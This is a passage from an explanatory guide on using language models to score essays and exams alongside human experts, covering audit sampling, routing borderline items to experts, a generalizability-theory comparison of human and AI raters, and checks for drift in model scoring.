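In theory, experts should review more items from groups where their scores vary more. The best number for each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its expert scores, a rule called Neyman allocation. But the team doesn't know those standard deviations beforehand. Liu and colleagues estimated them from the model's confidence, which lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems. The change in squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

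The worst result came from an overconfident model. It rated the answers in its top group as almost certainly well supported, so the rule cut the number of human reviews there from 25 to 5, but people accepted only 77% of those answers. Sampling the same share of every group is therefore the safer default, unless there is a reason to check particular items more closely. Very small groups can also make the estimates worse. With 100 labels and 40 groups, 30 of the groups had only two labels each, and halving the number of groups improved the estimates.

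### Dividing the work between experts and model

None of these corrections improves the score of a particular student or tool. Experts have to score some items themselves to do that. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that several models came close to the agreement between human markers, but it treats how models fit into the marking process as more important than whether one can replace people.

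One option is to use the model as a second rater, as exam boards have long done with older scoring software. A person and the model score each item independently, and another person settles the disagreements. In the history-taking exam, this would have sent only about a tenth of the scores to a panel. This method still requires one human score per item and misses errors that both raters make.

Sending only borderline items to experts saves more work. Suppose a model's scores for 1,000 policies follow a bell curve centred on the pass mark, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The differences between the experts' scores and the model's average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The model alone would make about 148 wrong decisions, but about 25 would remain if experts decided the 383 policies within 5 points of the pass mark.

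Experts can also review items on which repeated runs or different models disagree. Borderline and inconsistent items are not a random sample, so experts should also review a few of the other items, chosen at random. The project can then weight the groups and estimate the remaining error.

### Two human and seven AI raters

Another option is to average human and model scores. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) tested this in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, using writing tasks from the AP Chinese exam, which can earn American students college credit. Thirty college students each wrote two stories based on pictures and two email replies. Two trained human raters and seven AI models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6.

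A student's average depends partly on which tasks and raters the student happens to get. Generalizability theory measures how much each of these matters, then predicts how reliable the average would be with more or fewer of them. The result is a generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1:

G = V_s / [V_s + V_st/t + V_sr/r + V_e/(t × r)]

Here t is the number of tasks and r is the number of raters. V_s is the variance from real differences between students, V_st is the variance from students doing better on some tasks than on others, V_sr is the variance from raters ranking students differently, and V_e is the remaining variance.

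| Source of variance | Stories, human | Stories, AI | Emails, human | Emails, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (V_s) | 0.286 | 0.345 | 0.504 | 0.345 |
| Students and tasks (V_st) | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.297 | 0.433 |
| Students and raters (V_sr) | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| Remainder (V_e) | 0.068 | 0.311 | 0.088 | 0.396 |
| G with two tasks and two raters | 0.755 | 0.646 | 0.719 | 0.514 |

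With two tasks of each type and two raters, the coefficient across both types was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for AI. The formula suggests that five AI raters would be about as reliable as two humans on stories. No number of AI raters would match two humans on emails, where the AI coefficient with two tasks can't exceed 0.61 because adding raters doesn't reduce V_st.

One human and two AI raters were more reliable than three AI raters on both types of task, especially on emails. But on emails, one human and one AI rater did better than one human and two AI raters. Every rater had equal weight, so adding the second AI rater reduced the human's share of the average from a half to a third. Keeping the human's share at a half would probably avoid most of this loss.

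The coefficient measures how consistently raters order the students, but not how harshly they score. On one story, the two humans' averages were 3.69 and 4.07, while the AI averages ranged from 2.45 to 3.76. A school that combines scores should therefore use the same raters for every student or correct for harshness first. The exact coefficients are uncertain because they come from only 30 students and models that are now old, but the warning about equal weights applies to newer models too.

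### Checks as the set grows

A correction can go out of date when the items, the assessors or the model change. Rescoring the same anchor items is the most sensitive check for changes in how the model or the experts score. It can't show how the model handles new kinds of items, so experts also need to score a random sample of each new batch without seeing the model's scores.

Small random audits detect only large changes. If experts audit 50 items a month and the differences between model and expert scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the model's bias has to shift by about 0.45 points between two months for an 80% chance of detection. The 22 anchors in the earlier example can detect a shift of 0.3 points.

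Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A team that runs a separate test at the 5% level every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents GLIDE, a free software library whose monitoring methods remain valid however often a team checks the results.

Each new model version or prompt needs a new comparison with expert scores, even if the change seems minor. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a model that accepted or rejected answers after seeing examples in its prompt. Changing the balance of accepted and rejected examples could inflate measured accuracy but did not lower it. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging results over at least four different sets of examples. It tested only one pair of models, so the effect may differ with other models.

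The new comparison doesn't always require new expert scores. If the items are still typical, the team can run the new version on the old random sample and recalculate the differences. It must then rescore the full set with the new version, because the new correction doesn't apply to the old scores. But if the team uses those differences to improve the prompt, it needs a fresh random sample to measure the result.
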